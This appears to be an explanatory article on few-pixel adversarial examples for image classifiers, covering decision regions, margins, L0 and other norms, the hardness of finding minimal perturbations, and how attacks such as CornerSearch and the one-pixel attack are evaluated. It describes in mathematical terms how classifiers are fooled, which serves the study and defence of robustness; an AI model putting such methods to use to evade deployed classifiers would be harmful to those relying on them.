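# Decision Boundaries near Natural Images and Adversarial Examples That Change Only a Few Pixels

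## Images as points and classifiers as divisions of space

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "truck" or "7". An adversarial example is a picture altered so that the classifier labels it wrongly, even though a person would still label it correctly. Often the alteration shifts every pixel by a tiny amount. A sparse perturbation instead changes only a few pixels, sometimes just one, but may set them to any colour. Researchers explain how such a small edit can change the label by treating each picture as a point in a space with many dimensions, and the classifier as a way of dividing that space into regions.

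Two groups found in 2013 that deliberate changes to an image could make a classifier mislabel it. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, altered a handwritten 3 step by step until a simple classifier labelled it a 7. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, fooled deep networks with changes that people could hardly see, and named the altered images adversarial examples. Security researchers already knew a version of the problem, which Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace to 2004, when a few careful changes of wording got spam past email filters. An early study of few-pixel changes was *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), who altered an average of 32 of a digit's 784 pixels to get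 a wrong label of their choosing. A year later Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016), in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, asked whether one pixel could be enough, and Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) focused on that case in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*.

### The box of all images

A digital image is a list of numbers. A grey pixel has one number, its brightness, and a colour pixel has three, for red, green and blue. Image files usually store whole numbers from 0 to 255, and dividing them by 255 gives values between 0 and 1, which are the image's coordinates.

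An image with only two grey pixels can be represented as a point in a square, with one pixel's brightness giving the horizontal position and the other's giving the vertical position. An image with three grey pixels is a point in a cube. In general, an image with $n$ coordinates is a point in the $n$-dimensional box $[0,1]^n$. This box is called image space, and it contains all images of a given size. Distance and direction are calculated in it the same way as in a square or cube. Most points in image space look like the static on an untuned television. Natural images, meaning photographs and scans of the kind found in training and test data, take up an extremely small part of it.

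Three public collections of labelled images recur throughout the research:

- MNIST contains scans of the handwritten digits 0 to 9, each 28 by 28 grey pixels, so a digit has 784 coordinates.
- CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, among them cats, frogs and trucks. Each measures 32 by 32 pixels and, as Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, sets out, takes up 3,072 values, 1,024 for each colour.
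- ImageNet, in its usual form, contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Many networks take a crop of 224 by 224 colour pixels, which comes to 150,528 coordinates.

The limits of the box matter for few-pixel changes because a change to one pixel can easily exceed them. In their first experiments, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan sometimes pushed a pixel far beyond its valid range. A network will still compute a label for such a point, but the point lies outside image space and no image file could store it.

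### Logits, regions and the margin

A neural network classifier computes one score, called a logit, for each label. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write $Z(x)$ for the logits of an image $x$. A final step called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Softmax preserves the order of the labels, so the label with the highest logit is also the most probable, and the network predicts that label.

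Suppose a network gives a photograph of a cat the logits 4.1 for "cat", 3.3 for "dog" and less than 1 for everything else. The prediction is "cat", and its probability is $e^{0.8}$, or about 2.2, times that of "dog". The margin is the logit of the correct label minus the highest of the others:

$$m(x) = Z_c(x) - \max_{j \neq c} Z_j(x)$$

where $c$ is the correct label. For the cat it is 0.8. If somebody edits the photograph so that "cat" drops to 3.6 and "dog" rises to 3.9, the margin becomes −0.3 and the prediction is wrong. Neither logit has moved very far. The margin falls both when the correct logit drops and when a rival's logit rises, and an effective edit usually exploits both.

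All the points that receive the same label form that label's decision region. In *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) describe a classifier as a function that splits the whole box into separate sets, one per label. A standard CIFAR-10 network has no label for "none of these", so it assigns even pure static to one of its ten classes. The definition doesn't require a region to be connected or to contain only images that a person would label the same way.

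Regions meet at the decision boundary, the surface where two labels tie for the highest logit. The margin is zero where one of those two labels is correct. The boundary may also separate two wrong labels, such as "dog" and "frog" for the image of the cat, and there the margin is negative on both sides. The logits of an ordinary network vary continuously with the pixel values, so any straight line from a correctly classified image to a misclassified one passes through a point where the margin is zero. Looking for an adversarial example amounts to looking for a place where the zero-margin part of the boundary comes close to the image, and what counts as close depends on how one measures the change.

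### Four measures of a change

Write $\delta$ for the list of differences between the altered image and the original, coordinate by coordinate. Four measures of its size are in common use:

- The L0 norm counts the pixels that differ.
- The L1 norm adds up the absolute differences, $\sum_i |\delta_i|$.
- The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$.
- The L-infinity norm is the largest single difference, $\max_i |\delta_i|$.

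Take a toy image of four grey pixels with the values (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4), and alter it in two ways.

| Altered image | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.5, **0.1**, 0.4): one pixel much darker | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| (**0.3**, **0.6**, **1.0**, **0.5**): every pixel slightly brighter | 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The one-pixel change is smaller by L0 but eight times larger by L-infinity. It is also larger by L1 and L2 in this tiny image, but that does not hold at realistic sizes. Brightening all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.1 produces a change of 78.4 by L1 and 2.8 by L2, while turning one pixel from black to white produces a change of 1 by all four norms. A drastic change to one pixel of a full-sized image can therefore be small by L0, L1 and L2, even though it is the largest possible by L-infinity.

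Colour images need a convention for L0, because one pixel has three coordinates. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel as changed if any of its three colour values differs. Under this convention, turning one pixel from black to white measures 1 by L0, compared with 3 by L1, about 1.7 by L2 and 1 by L-infinity. Shafahi and colleagues point out that L0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling a change should double its norm but leaves the number of altered pixels the same.

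None of the four matches human perception perfectly. Carlini and Wagner rely on earlier work that found that such norms reasonably approximate how different two images look to a person, and they leave finding a better measure to future research. L-infinity and L2 suit changes that are hard to see because they are faint everywhere, while L0 suits changes that leave most of the picture untouched.

For an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units, the smallest misleading changes that Szegedy and colleagues found averaged 0.058 per pixel (as a root mean square), which over 784 pixels is an L2 length of about 1.6. Changing a single grey pixel gives a length of at most 1. Random noise of 0.3 per pixel, about five times as long as the misleading changes, caused an error on only 5% of the digits. The length of a change is therefore a poor guide to its effect unless one also knows its direction,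 and changing only a few pixels allows very few directions.

### Slices through the image

A slice of image space contains every image that can be made from an original image by varying only a chosen set of pixels, called the support. Those pixels can take any valid values, while every other pixel keeps its original value.

If the support is one grey pixel, the slice is a straight segment of length 1. It runs through the original image, parallel to one axis, from one wall of the box to the opposite wall. One colour pixel gives a three-dimensional cube. Five grey pixels give a five-dimensional box, and five colour pixels give a fifteen-dimensional one.

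The k-pixel neighbourhood of an image consists of all valid images that differ from it in at most $k$ pixels. It is the union of all the slices whose support has $k$ pixels. This union includes images with fewer changes, since a pixel in the support can keep its old value. The customary term for the neighbourhood is "$\ell_0$-ball", though its shape is nothing like a ball. Deng, He and colleagues (2026) use the term in *FOCUSBRANCH*, which describes software for proving that a network's label holds throughout such a neighbourhood.

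Su and colleagues draw these neighbourhoods for an image of three grey pixels, where image space is a cube. The one-pixel neighbourhood is three perpendicular lines that cross at the image, and the two-pixel neighbourhood is three planes through the same point. Almost all of the cube lies outside both. With hundreds or thousands of grey pixels, the one-pixel neighbourhood has that many lines, all crossing at the original image.

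Such a star has gaps between its arms. Two altered versions of a digit, one with a changed pixel in the top left corner and one with a changed pixel in the bottom right, both lie in the one-pixel neighbourhood. The point halfway between them has two changed pixels, so it lies outside. A round ball has no such gaps, because the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

A small L2 ball around the image, of radius 0.1 for example, allows slight movement in all 784 directions at once, whereas the star-shaped one-pixel neighbourhood allows a long movement along one axis at a time. Most of the ball lies outside the star, and the star's arms extend well beyond the ball. A network can therefore assign the same label throughout the ball but a different one far out along an arm, or the same label along every arm but a different one somewhere in the ball. A result about faint changes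 to every pixel does not necessarily apply to changes in only a few.

There are $\binom{N}{k}$ slices, one for each way to choose $k$ of the $N$ pixels, and this number grows very quickly with $k$.

| Image | Pixels | Coordinates | One-pixel slices | Five-pixel slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 28 × 28 grey | 784 | 784 | 784 | about 2.4 trillion |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 colour | 1,024 | 3,072 | 1,024 | about 9.3 trillion |
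| ImageNet crop, 224 × 224 colour | 50,176 | 150,528 | 50,176 | about 2.6 × 10²¹ |

With 256 brightness levels, the one-pixel neighbourhood of a grey digit image holds 199,921 images, few enough for a computer to try them all. Trying every five-pixel change is impractical. One digit has 2.4 trillion five-pixel slices, and each slice holds about 1.1 trillion images at the same 256 levels. Even a program that checked only one image per slice, at a million slices per second, would need four weeks.

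The one-pixel slices of an image make up a tiny fraction of image space. At 256 levels per colour, the 1,024 slices of a CIFAR-10 photograph contain about 17 billion images between them, while the whole box contains about $10^{7398}$. In the continuous box, where values may fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the slices have no volume, just as a line drawn through a room has no volume. A point chosen at random from the box therefore has zero probability of landing on one.

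A few altered pixels hardly affect people's ability to recognize an image. Papernot and colleagues tested this on digits with 349 online participants, who correctly read 95.3% of the unaltered digits and about 90% of the altered ones when no more than about a seventh of the pixels (about 112 of 784) had changed. People may notice the changes and still read the digit correctly, since Su and colleagues note that alterations to about 4% of the pixels can be obvious to the eye.

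So a person would give nearly every image in these slices the same label as the original, and the slices have zero volume in image space. Yet for many natural images and many trained networks, part of at least one slice lies outside the classifier's region for the correct label, where the margin is below zero.

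## When a few-pixel change succeeds: the formal conditions

An untargeted attack on a classifier succeeds if it produces any wrong label, such as dog, frog or truck for a photograph of a cat. In a targeted attack, only one wrong label, chosen in advance, counts as success. Either attack can succeed only if the k-pixel neighbourhood of the image overlaps a region of image space where the classifier assigns a label that counts as success.

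Let $x$ be a correctly classified image with the correct label $c$. Write $B_k(x)$ for its k-pixel neighbourhood and $R_j$ for the decision region of label $j$. An untargeted attack that may change $k$ pixels can succeed exactly when the neighbourhood meets the union of the wrong regions:

$$B_k(x) \cap \bigcup_{j \neq c} R_j \neq \varnothing$$

In terms of the margin, the same condition is that some valid image $x'$ in $B_k(x)$ satisfies $m(x') < 0$. This form is more useful for a search, because the margin shows whether an edit has brought the image nearer to a wrong region even when the label stays the same. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses the margin in an attack that makes random changes to a few pixels and keeps a change only if the margin falls.

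For a targeted attack on a label $t$, the neighbourhood must meet one specific region, so the condition is $B_k(x) \cap R_t \neq \varnothing$. As an inequality, some valid image $x'$ in the neighbourhood must satisfy

$$Z_t(x') > \max_{j \neq t} Z_j(x')$$

The maximum runs over every label except the target, so the target must overtake all of them, not only the correct label. Suppose a network has three labels and changing one pixel alters its logits as follows.

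| Label | Logit before | Logit after |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 5 | 3 |
| Label A | 4 | 5 |
| Target T | 3 | 4.5 |

The margin falls from 1 to −2 and the network now predicts A, so the untargeted attack has succeeded. The targeted attack on T has failed because T still trails A by 0.5, although it now leads the correct label by 1.5. The softmax probability of T rises from 9% to 35%, but that of A reaches 57%. To reach T, the attacker needs a change that raises T's score more than A's.

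### Why the untargeted count is the smallest targeted count

Write $k_t(x)$ for the smallest number of pixels that can bring the image into the region of label $t$, and $k^*(x)$ for the smallest number that can bring it into any wrong region. If an untargeted attack succeeds with $k$ pixels, the altered image lies in the region of some wrong label $t$, so $k_t(x) \leq k$ for that label. Conversely, every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so $k^*(x)$ cannot exceed any of the targeted counts. Together these give

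$$k^*(x) = \min_{t \neq c} k_t(x)$$

Carlini and Wagner used this relation directly, treating an untargeted attack as a faster, often less accurate substitute for attacking every wrong label in turn and keeping the closest result. The average number of pixels their attack changed shows how much the easiest and hardest labels can differ.

| Images | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
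|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8.5 | 16 | 33 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.9 | 13 | 24 |
| ImageNet | 48 | 410 | 5,200 |

The gap is widest on ImageNet, which has 999 wrong labels instead of nine. The network took images of 299 by 299 pixels, so reaching the easiest target meant changing about 0.05% of the pixels, and reaching the hardest meant changing about 6%. To save time, Carlini and Wagner tried a random sample of 100 labels on each ImageNet image, which may have missed both the easiest and the hardest one.

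Success rates differ in the same way. Su and colleagues tried to move each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images to each of the nine wrong labels by changing one pixel. They succeeded in 23.46% of attempts, and 73.8% of the images reached at least one wrong label. If the nine attempts on each image had succeeded independently at the 23.46% rate, about 91% of the images would have reached one. The successes must therefore have been concentrated on certain images.

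### A fixed budget or the fewest pixels

Researchers either fix the number of pixels in advance and search for the change with the lowest margin, or search for the smallest number of pixels that works.

| | Fixed budget | Minimum count |
|---|---|---|
| Given | An image and a number $k$ | An image |
| Objective | $\min_{x' \in B_k(x)} m(x')$ | $\min_{x' \in [0,1]^n} \lVert x' - x \rVert_0$ subject to $m(x') < 0$ |
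| Answer | Success if the lowest margin is negative | The minimum pixel count $k^*(x)$ |

The targeted versions replace $m(x')$ with $\max_{j \neq t} Z_j(x') - Z_t(x')$, which is negative exactly when the target has the highest logit.

A perfect solution to either problem would also solve the other. Each neighbourhood contains all the smaller ones, so a budget of $k$ is enough exactly when $k \geq k^*(x)$. One could therefore find $k^*(x)$ by trying budgets of 1, 2, 3 and so on until one is enough.

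Each practical attack suits one problem or the other. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019) introduced one of each kind. CornerSearch tests every pixel separately at extreme colours, combines the most promising changes, and increases $k$ until the label changes. PGD₀ keeps $k$ fixed and follows the gradient, which measures how the network's output responds to small changes in each colour value. A single run of CornerSearch gives a result for every budget up to its limit, whereas PGD₀ needs a new run for each. The random search of Croce and colleagues always changes as many pixels as its budget allows, so that number doesn't show how few would have been enough.

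Papers report fixed-budget results as a success rate or as robust accuracy. The success rate usually covers only the images that the network originally classified correctly, while robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the network still classifies correctly under attack. If a network labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack changes the label of 720 of those, the success rate is 80% and the robust accuracy is 18%.

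### Conventions that change the answer

Two studies can report different pixel counts for the same network and both be right, because the conditions leave several details open.

The size of a change can be counted in pixels or in coordinates, which are the individual colour values. According to Carlini and Wagner, the attack of Papernot and colleagues counts coordinates, so recolouring one pixel can count as three changes. Changing $k$ coordinates alters at most $k$ pixels, so a limit of $k$ pixels allows every change that a limit of $k$ coordinates allows. Croce and colleagues ran their random search under both rules on a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist small L2 changes. The network misclassified 85.7% of test images when the search could change 24 pixels, and 63.4% when it could change 24 coordinates.

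Enforcing the valid range of pixel values can matter even more. In *SparseFool*, Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018) tested a method that ignored the range. It changed the label of almost 100% of ImageNet images while altering an average of 0.037% of the pixels. When they clipped the altered values back into the range, the success rate dropped to 13%. Clipping barely affects a faint change spread over the whole image, but it reduces the large steps at each pixel that a few-pixel change depends on.

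Image files also restrict each colour value to one of 256 levels. Every such image is a point in the continuous box, so the minimum count over real values is never larger than the minimum over 8-bit values. Carlini and Wagner searched over real values and then rounded. When rounding made an attack fail, they adjusted one value at a time until it succeeded again, which always worked. Attacks such as CornerSearch that set pixels only to extreme colours avoid the problem because 0 and 1 are both valid 8-bit levels.

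A tie makes the margin exactly zero, so it is not a success under the strict inequality $m(x') < 0$. It is not safe either under the definition Deng and colleagues use, in which a network is robust only if the margin is positive throughout the neighbourhood. A tie does count as a success under Carlini and Wagner's formula for targeted attacks. Exact ties should be rare in practice, and software breaks them by a fixed rule, such as taking the first label in the list.

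*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which documents a software library, describes a targeted attack in which the target's logit must exceed every other logit by at least a chosen amount $\kappa$. Raising $\kappa$ can raise the pixel count but never lower it. It can also break the rule that the untargeted count equals the smallest targeted one. Suppose $\kappa = 1$ in the example above, and the untargeted attack requires only that some wrong label lead the correct one by 1. The untargeted attack still succeeds because A leads the correct label by 2, but a targeted attack on A now fails because A leads T by only 0.5.

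A threshold can also determine when a search stops. Su and colleagues stopped each search after 75 rounds, or earlier if the target's probability passed 99%, which requires its logit to exceed every other logit by at least 4.6. They counted any image that received the target label as a success, even if the probability was below 99%.

The untargeted condition above compares the network's output with the true label, but Croce and Hein, Modas and colleagues, and Deng and colleagues compare it with the network's original prediction. The two definitions agree when the network classifies the original image correctly. If the network already misclassifies a cat as a dog, the minimum number of changed pixels is 0 under the first definition and at least 1 under the second. Under the second, an edit that corrects the prediction to "cat" would count as a successful attack.

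Images that the network already misclassifies need no change, and these zeros can lower the average. Carlini and Wagner attacked the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images with a network that was 80% accurate, and they note that 20% of cases need no change when any wrong label will do. If 200 of the images contributed zeros to the average of 5.9 pixels, the average for the rest was about 7.4. On ImageNet they kept only images that the network had classified correctly. Su and colleagues drew their images at random from the test set, on which their network was 86.7% accurate. Such a draw contains about 133 misclassified images per 1,000, which inflate the untargeted success rate unless they are removed.

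### Why the search is hard

A computer that checked a million images per second would take about five hours to try all of the roughly 17 billion one-pixel changes to an 8-bit CIFAR-10 image. Changing two pixels gives about $1.5 \times 10^{20}$ possible images, which would take the same computer nearly five million years.

Continuous optimisation avoids such lists by moving gradually downhill, but this is difficult in the k-pixel neighbourhood. The neighbourhood is not convex, because a straight line between two of its points can pass through the gaps between its arms. A search that has already changed k pixels therefore cannot gradually replace one change with a better one elsewhere. It has to undo the first change completely or jump. The L0 norm also gives no slope to follow, since adjusting a pixel that has already changed leaves the count the same.

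Fixing which pixels can change removes the combinatorial part of the problem, because the images reachable by changing only those pixels form a box, which is convex. The margin can still vary irregularly within that box.

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied networks of ReLU units, the common type of unit that replaces negative values with zero. They considered inputs made only of zeros and ones, like an image in pure black and white, and proved that deciding whether flipping at most $k$ of these values can change a network's output is NP-complete. NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose solutions are quick to check. No known method solves every instance of such a problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. There is therefore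 probably no fast method that works for every network.

The proof translates vertex cover, a known hard problem, into a question about pixels. Given a set of points, some of them joined by lines, vertex cover is the problem of deciding whether you can choose at most $k$ points so that every line has a chosen point at one or both ends. Barceló and colleagues build a network with one input pixel per point. ReLU units can carry out the necessary logic. For inputs of 0 or 1, $\max(0, a + b - 1)$ equals 1 only if $a$ and $b$ are both 1, and $\max(0, 1 - a)$ swaps 0 and 1. The network outputs 1 exactly when every line has a white pixel at one or both ends.

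An all-black image gives the output 0. Turning $k$ pixels white changes the output exactly when the corresponding points cover every line. For three points joined in a triangle, any single point leaves the opposite line uncovered, so the minimum pixel count is 2. A fast method for finding the minimum pixel count for every network would therefore solve vertex cover quickly.

The result concerns the worst case, since Barceló and colleagues built these networks to make the problem hard. It may be easier for a network trained on photographs. They show that it is easy for a linear classifier, which only adds up weighted pixel values, because one can rank the pixels by how much flipping each one helps and flip the top $k$. This method requires that each pixel can be set independently. *Hard to Explain* (2024) proves that the linear problem becomes NP-complete when the altered input must also pass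 a second linear test, which represents a check that the input still resembles ordinary data.

Modas and colleagues describe minimising the L1 norm as the most common way around the difficulty. This problem is convex if the boundary is flat, and its solutions tend to be sparse. On a flat boundary with no limits on pixel values, the smallest L1 change that crosses the boundary alters only the pixel with the greatest effect per unit of brightness, whereas the smallest L2 change alters every pixel that has any effect.

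Because pixel values are confined to a box, the solution with the smallest total change (the L1 norm) may not change the fewest pixels. Suppose that the margin is 1.5, and that it falls by 3 for each unit of brightness added to pixel A and by 2 for each unit added to pixel B. Pixel A is nearly white and can brighten by only 0.2, while pixel B is black. Brightening B alone by 0.75 brings the margin to zero. The L1 solution instead brightens A by 0.2 and B by 0.45, which lowers the total change to 0.65 but changes two pixels. In Croce and Hein's test on a CIFAR-10 network, SparseFool, the L1 method from Modas and colleagues, changed an average of 16.1 pixels, compared with 2.75 for CornerSearch.

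### What a found example and a failed search prove

Anyone can check an adversarial example by running the network once on the altered image and counting the pixels that differ from the original. If the label is wrong, the minimum number of pixels that must change to cause an error is at most that count, however the example was found. A failed search rules out adversarial examples with a given number of changed pixels only if it tries every such change, as it can for one pixel of an 8-bit image.

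Croce and Hein's test shows how large the error can be. They ran five attacks on the same CIFAR-10 network, and the median number of changed pixels ranged from 2 for CornerSearch to 47 for the attack by Papernot and colleagues. Someone who had run only the Papernot attack might have concluded that a typical image could withstand changes to dozens of pixels.

Averages over successful attacks can also mislead, because they leave out the difficult images on which an attack fails. On MNIST, another attack changed slightly fewer pixels on average than CornerSearch (8.82 against 9.21), but it succeeded on 92% of the digits, compared with 97% for CornerSearch, and its median was higher.

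The problem is just as serious with a fixed budget. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares seven attacks, each allowed to change 20 pixels, on a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist few-pixel changes. Five left robust accuracy above 80%, while the strongest lowered it to 58.0%. On this network the gradient tended to rank pixels in the wrong order, which weakened the attacks that relied on it most. The strongest attack missed some images that others broke, and pooling its results with those of three others lowered the figure to 56.3%. The true robust accuracy is therefore at most 56.3% and could be much lower.

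Ruling out adversarial examples in a stated neighbourhood of an image requires a certificate, which is a proof that no image in that neighbourhood changes the prediction. Programs called verifiers can sometimes produce one. A successful attack gives an upper limit on the minimum number of pixels that must change, and a certificate gives a lower limit. If a verifier proves that changing three or fewer pixels of a correctly classified image never changes the prediction, and an attack changes it by altering seven, the minimum is 4, 5, 6 or 7.

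## Crossing a flat boundary with chosen pixels and with random pixels

For a linear classifier with two labels, we can calculate the minimum pixel count exactly, without an attack or a verifier. Such a classifier multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds the results, which makes its decision boundary flat. For images of two grey pixels, the boundary is a straight line across the square of possible images. With three pixels it is a plane, and with more it is a hyperplane, the equivalent flat surface in higher dimensions. A neural network's boundary bends, but where it is nearly flat close to an image, the results for linear classifiers hold approximately for the network.

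### Sorting pixels by their effect

Let $x_i$ be the value of pixel $i$, $w_i$ its weight and $b$ a fixed offset. The margin is

$$m(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$$

Darkening a pixel with a positive weight lowers the margin, and so does brightening a pixel with a negative weight. Either way, the margin falls furthest when the pixel reaches the end of its range. The largest possible effect of pixel $i$ is therefore

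$$e_i = \begin{cases} w_i x_i & \text{if } w_i \geq 0 \text{ (turn the pixel black)} \\ |w_i|(1 - x_i) & \text{if } w_i < 0 \text{ (turn the pixel white)} \end{cases}$$

Sort the effects from largest to smallest and write them $e_{(1)} \geq e_{(2)} \geq \dots$. The minimum pixel count is the smallest $k$ for which

$$e_{(1)} + e_{(2)} + \dots + e_{(k)} > m(x)$$

When this inequality holds, $k$ pixels are enough, because setting the top $k$ pixels to the ends of their ranges gives a valid image with a negative margin.

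Now suppose the inequality fails, so that the top $k$ effects add up to no more than the margin. Any image in the k-pixel neighbourhood differs from the original in at most $k$ pixels, and each changed pixel lowers the margin by at most its own effect. No set of $k$ effects adds up to more than the top $k$, so the margin cannot drop below zero, and $k$ pixels are not enough. Both halves of the proof rely on the fact that, in a linear classifier, changing one pixel has the same effect whatever the values of the others.

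Take an image of five grey pixels and a classifier with an offset of 0.91.

| Pixel | Weight | Value | Best new value | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 2 | −1.5 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 4 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.04 |

The margin is 1.6 − 0.6 + 0.2 − 0.15 + 0.04 + 0.91 = 2.0. Turning pixel 1 black leaves a margin of 0.4. Turning pixel 2 white as well lowers the margin to −0.5, so the minimum pixel count is 2. Once pixel 1 is black, any value above about 0.67 for pixel 2 makes the margin negative, so pixel 2 doesn't have to be fully white.

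The order depends on the pixels' starting values as well as their weights. If pixel 1 had started at 0.1, turning it black would have lowered the margin by only 0.2, despite its weight of 2.

Most other choices of pixels fail in this example. Pixels 1, 3, 4 and 5 together lower the margin by only 1.99, so a successful support has to contain both pixel 1 and pixel 2.

| Pixels changed | Possible supports | Successful supports |
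|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 |
| 3 | 10 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 |

Verifiers apply the sorting rule to linear functions that bound a network's margin. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks*, extended the rule from grey to colour pixels. The extended rule sets each of a pixel's three colour values to whichever end of its range lowers the margin, and the pixel's effect is the sum of the three reductions. If the weights for red, green and blue are 0.5, −0.4 and 0.1, and the values are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the effect is 0.3 + 0.28 + 0.02 = 0.6.

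The gaps between the arms of the k-pixel neighbourhood make it difficult to search, but they do not matter when the boundary is flat. If every image in the neighbourhood lies on the correct side of a flat boundary, so does every point on a straight line between two of them. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen point out that a linear function has the same minimum over the neighbourhood as over the solid shape that fills in its gaps.

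### Several labels

With more than two labels, a linear classifier has a set of weights for each label, and the correct label has a separate lead over each rival. Deng and colleagues define one margin function per rival and take the lowest value. Each function is linear, and its weights are the difference between the two labels' weights, so each rival has its own sorted list of pixel effects. An untargeted attack can use whichever list requires changing the fewest pixels.

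The label with the second-highest logit may not be the easiest to reach. Suppose "dog" trails "cat" by 1, but no pixel can close the gap by more than 0.3. Reaching "dog" then takes at least four pixels. "Truck" trails by 2, but one pixel is enough to reach it because that pixel closes the gap by 2.2. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) makes the same point about L2 distance, explaining that the nearest label in a linear classifier is the one with the smallest ratio of logit gap to the length of the difference between the two labels' weight vectors.

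A targeted attack is harder because the same change has to make the target label score higher than every other label. In the next example, pixels 1 and 2 start black.

| Change | Correct label | Label A | Target T |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Pixel 1 white | 2 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Pixel 2 white | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Both white | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |

Pixel 1 alone takes T past the correct label, and pixel 2 alone takes T past A. Each sorted list therefore gives a count of one, but no single pixel takes T past both labels, so the minimum pixel count for T is two. In general, the largest count from the separate lists is only a lower limit on the number of pixels a targeted attack needs.

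The rule of moving each pixel to the end of its range can also fail. Suppose the correct label has a logit of 2, T has 1.5 and A has 0, and brightening a black pixel by $s$ raises T by $s$ and A by $3s$. T overtakes the correct label once $s$ passes 0.5, but A overtakes T once $s$ passes 0.75. The pixel has to be a medium grey to produce label T, because turning it white produces label A.

The difficult step is choosing the support. Once it is fixed, the targeted conditions are linear inequalities in the pixel values, which standard linear programming solves quickly.

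### Random supports and the dual norm

Sorting finds the best support. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) studied random supports. They measured changes with the $L_p$ norms, $\left(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$, a family that includes L1, L2 and L-infinity.

Let $V$ be the set of coordinates that may change, and $w_V$ the list of their weights. The lemma of Godfrey and colleagues gives the shortest change that reaches the flat boundary without altering any other coordinate:

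$$\min \lVert \delta \rVert_p = \frac{|m(x)|}{\lVert w_V \rVert_q}, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1$$

The norm in the denominator is the dual of the norm that measures the change. L2 is its own dual, while L1 and L-infinity are duals of each other. The formula follows from Hölder's inequality, which implies that a change $\delta$ can alter the margin by at most $\lVert w_V \rVert_q \lVert \delta \rVert_p$. Some change always attains this limit, so the shortest change that brings the margin to zero has length equal to the margin divided by $\lVert w_V \rVert_q$.

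For pixels 1 and 2 of the five-pixel image, the weights are 2 and −1.5 and the margin is 2.

| Measure of the change | Dual norm of the weights | Distance to the boundary | New values of pixels 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 3.5 | 0.57 | 0.23 and 0.97 |
| L2 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.16 and 0.88 |
| L1 | 2 | 1 | −0.2 and 0.4 |

In the last row, the formula gives a pixel value of −0.2, which is invalid, because the lemma doesn't account for the limits on pixel values. It also gives a finite L-infinity distance of about 4.2 for pixels 3 and 5, but no pixel can change by more than 1, so changing only those two can never cross the boundary. The lemma therefore gives only a lower bound on the distance to a valid image.

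The next step is to find how large $\lVert w_V \rVert_q$ is for a random support. If chance picks $d$ of the $n$ coordinates, each has a probability of $d/n$ of being in the support. On average, the support therefore holds that share of the sum of the weights' $q$-th powers:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert w_V \rVert_q^q\right] = \frac{d}{n} \lVert w \rVert_q^q, \qquad \text{which suggests} \qquad \lVert w_V \rVert_q \approx \left(\frac{d}{n}\right)^{1/q} \lVert w \rVert_q$$

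An attack with budget $\varepsilon$ can make any change of norm at most $\varepsilon$, so it reaches the boundary if the margin is at most $\varepsilon \lVert w_V \rVert_q$. Under the estimate, the success rate depends only on $\varepsilon (d/n)^{1/q}$. An attack limited to 1% of the coordinates therefore needs an L-infinity budget 100 times as large, or an L2 budget 10 times as large, to succeed as often as an attack on all of them.

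The estimate is approximate, except in the L-infinity case, because the average of a root is usually lower than the root of the average. In the five-pixel example, it gives an L2 norm of 1.61 for the weights of a random pair, but the average over the ten pairs is 1.44. Individual pairs range from 0.31 to 2.5, and the estimate does not show this spread.

Godfrey and colleagues tested the scaling on three trained networks: a small convolutional network for MNIST, a ResNet-9 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. For each image, they drew a new random set of coordinates. They then ran 16 steps of projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly steps along the gradient and returns to the permitted set of changes. They tried 32 budgets and 32 support sizes on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and eight of each on ImageNet, where they used 10,000 images.

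The curve of attack success against budget was different for each support size. Rescaling the budget by $d/n$ for L-infinity, or by $\sqrt{d/n}$ for L2, made the curves for each network nearly coincide. A formula derived from a two-label linear classifier had thus predicted how attack success would vary with support size on deep networks with up to 1,000 labels.

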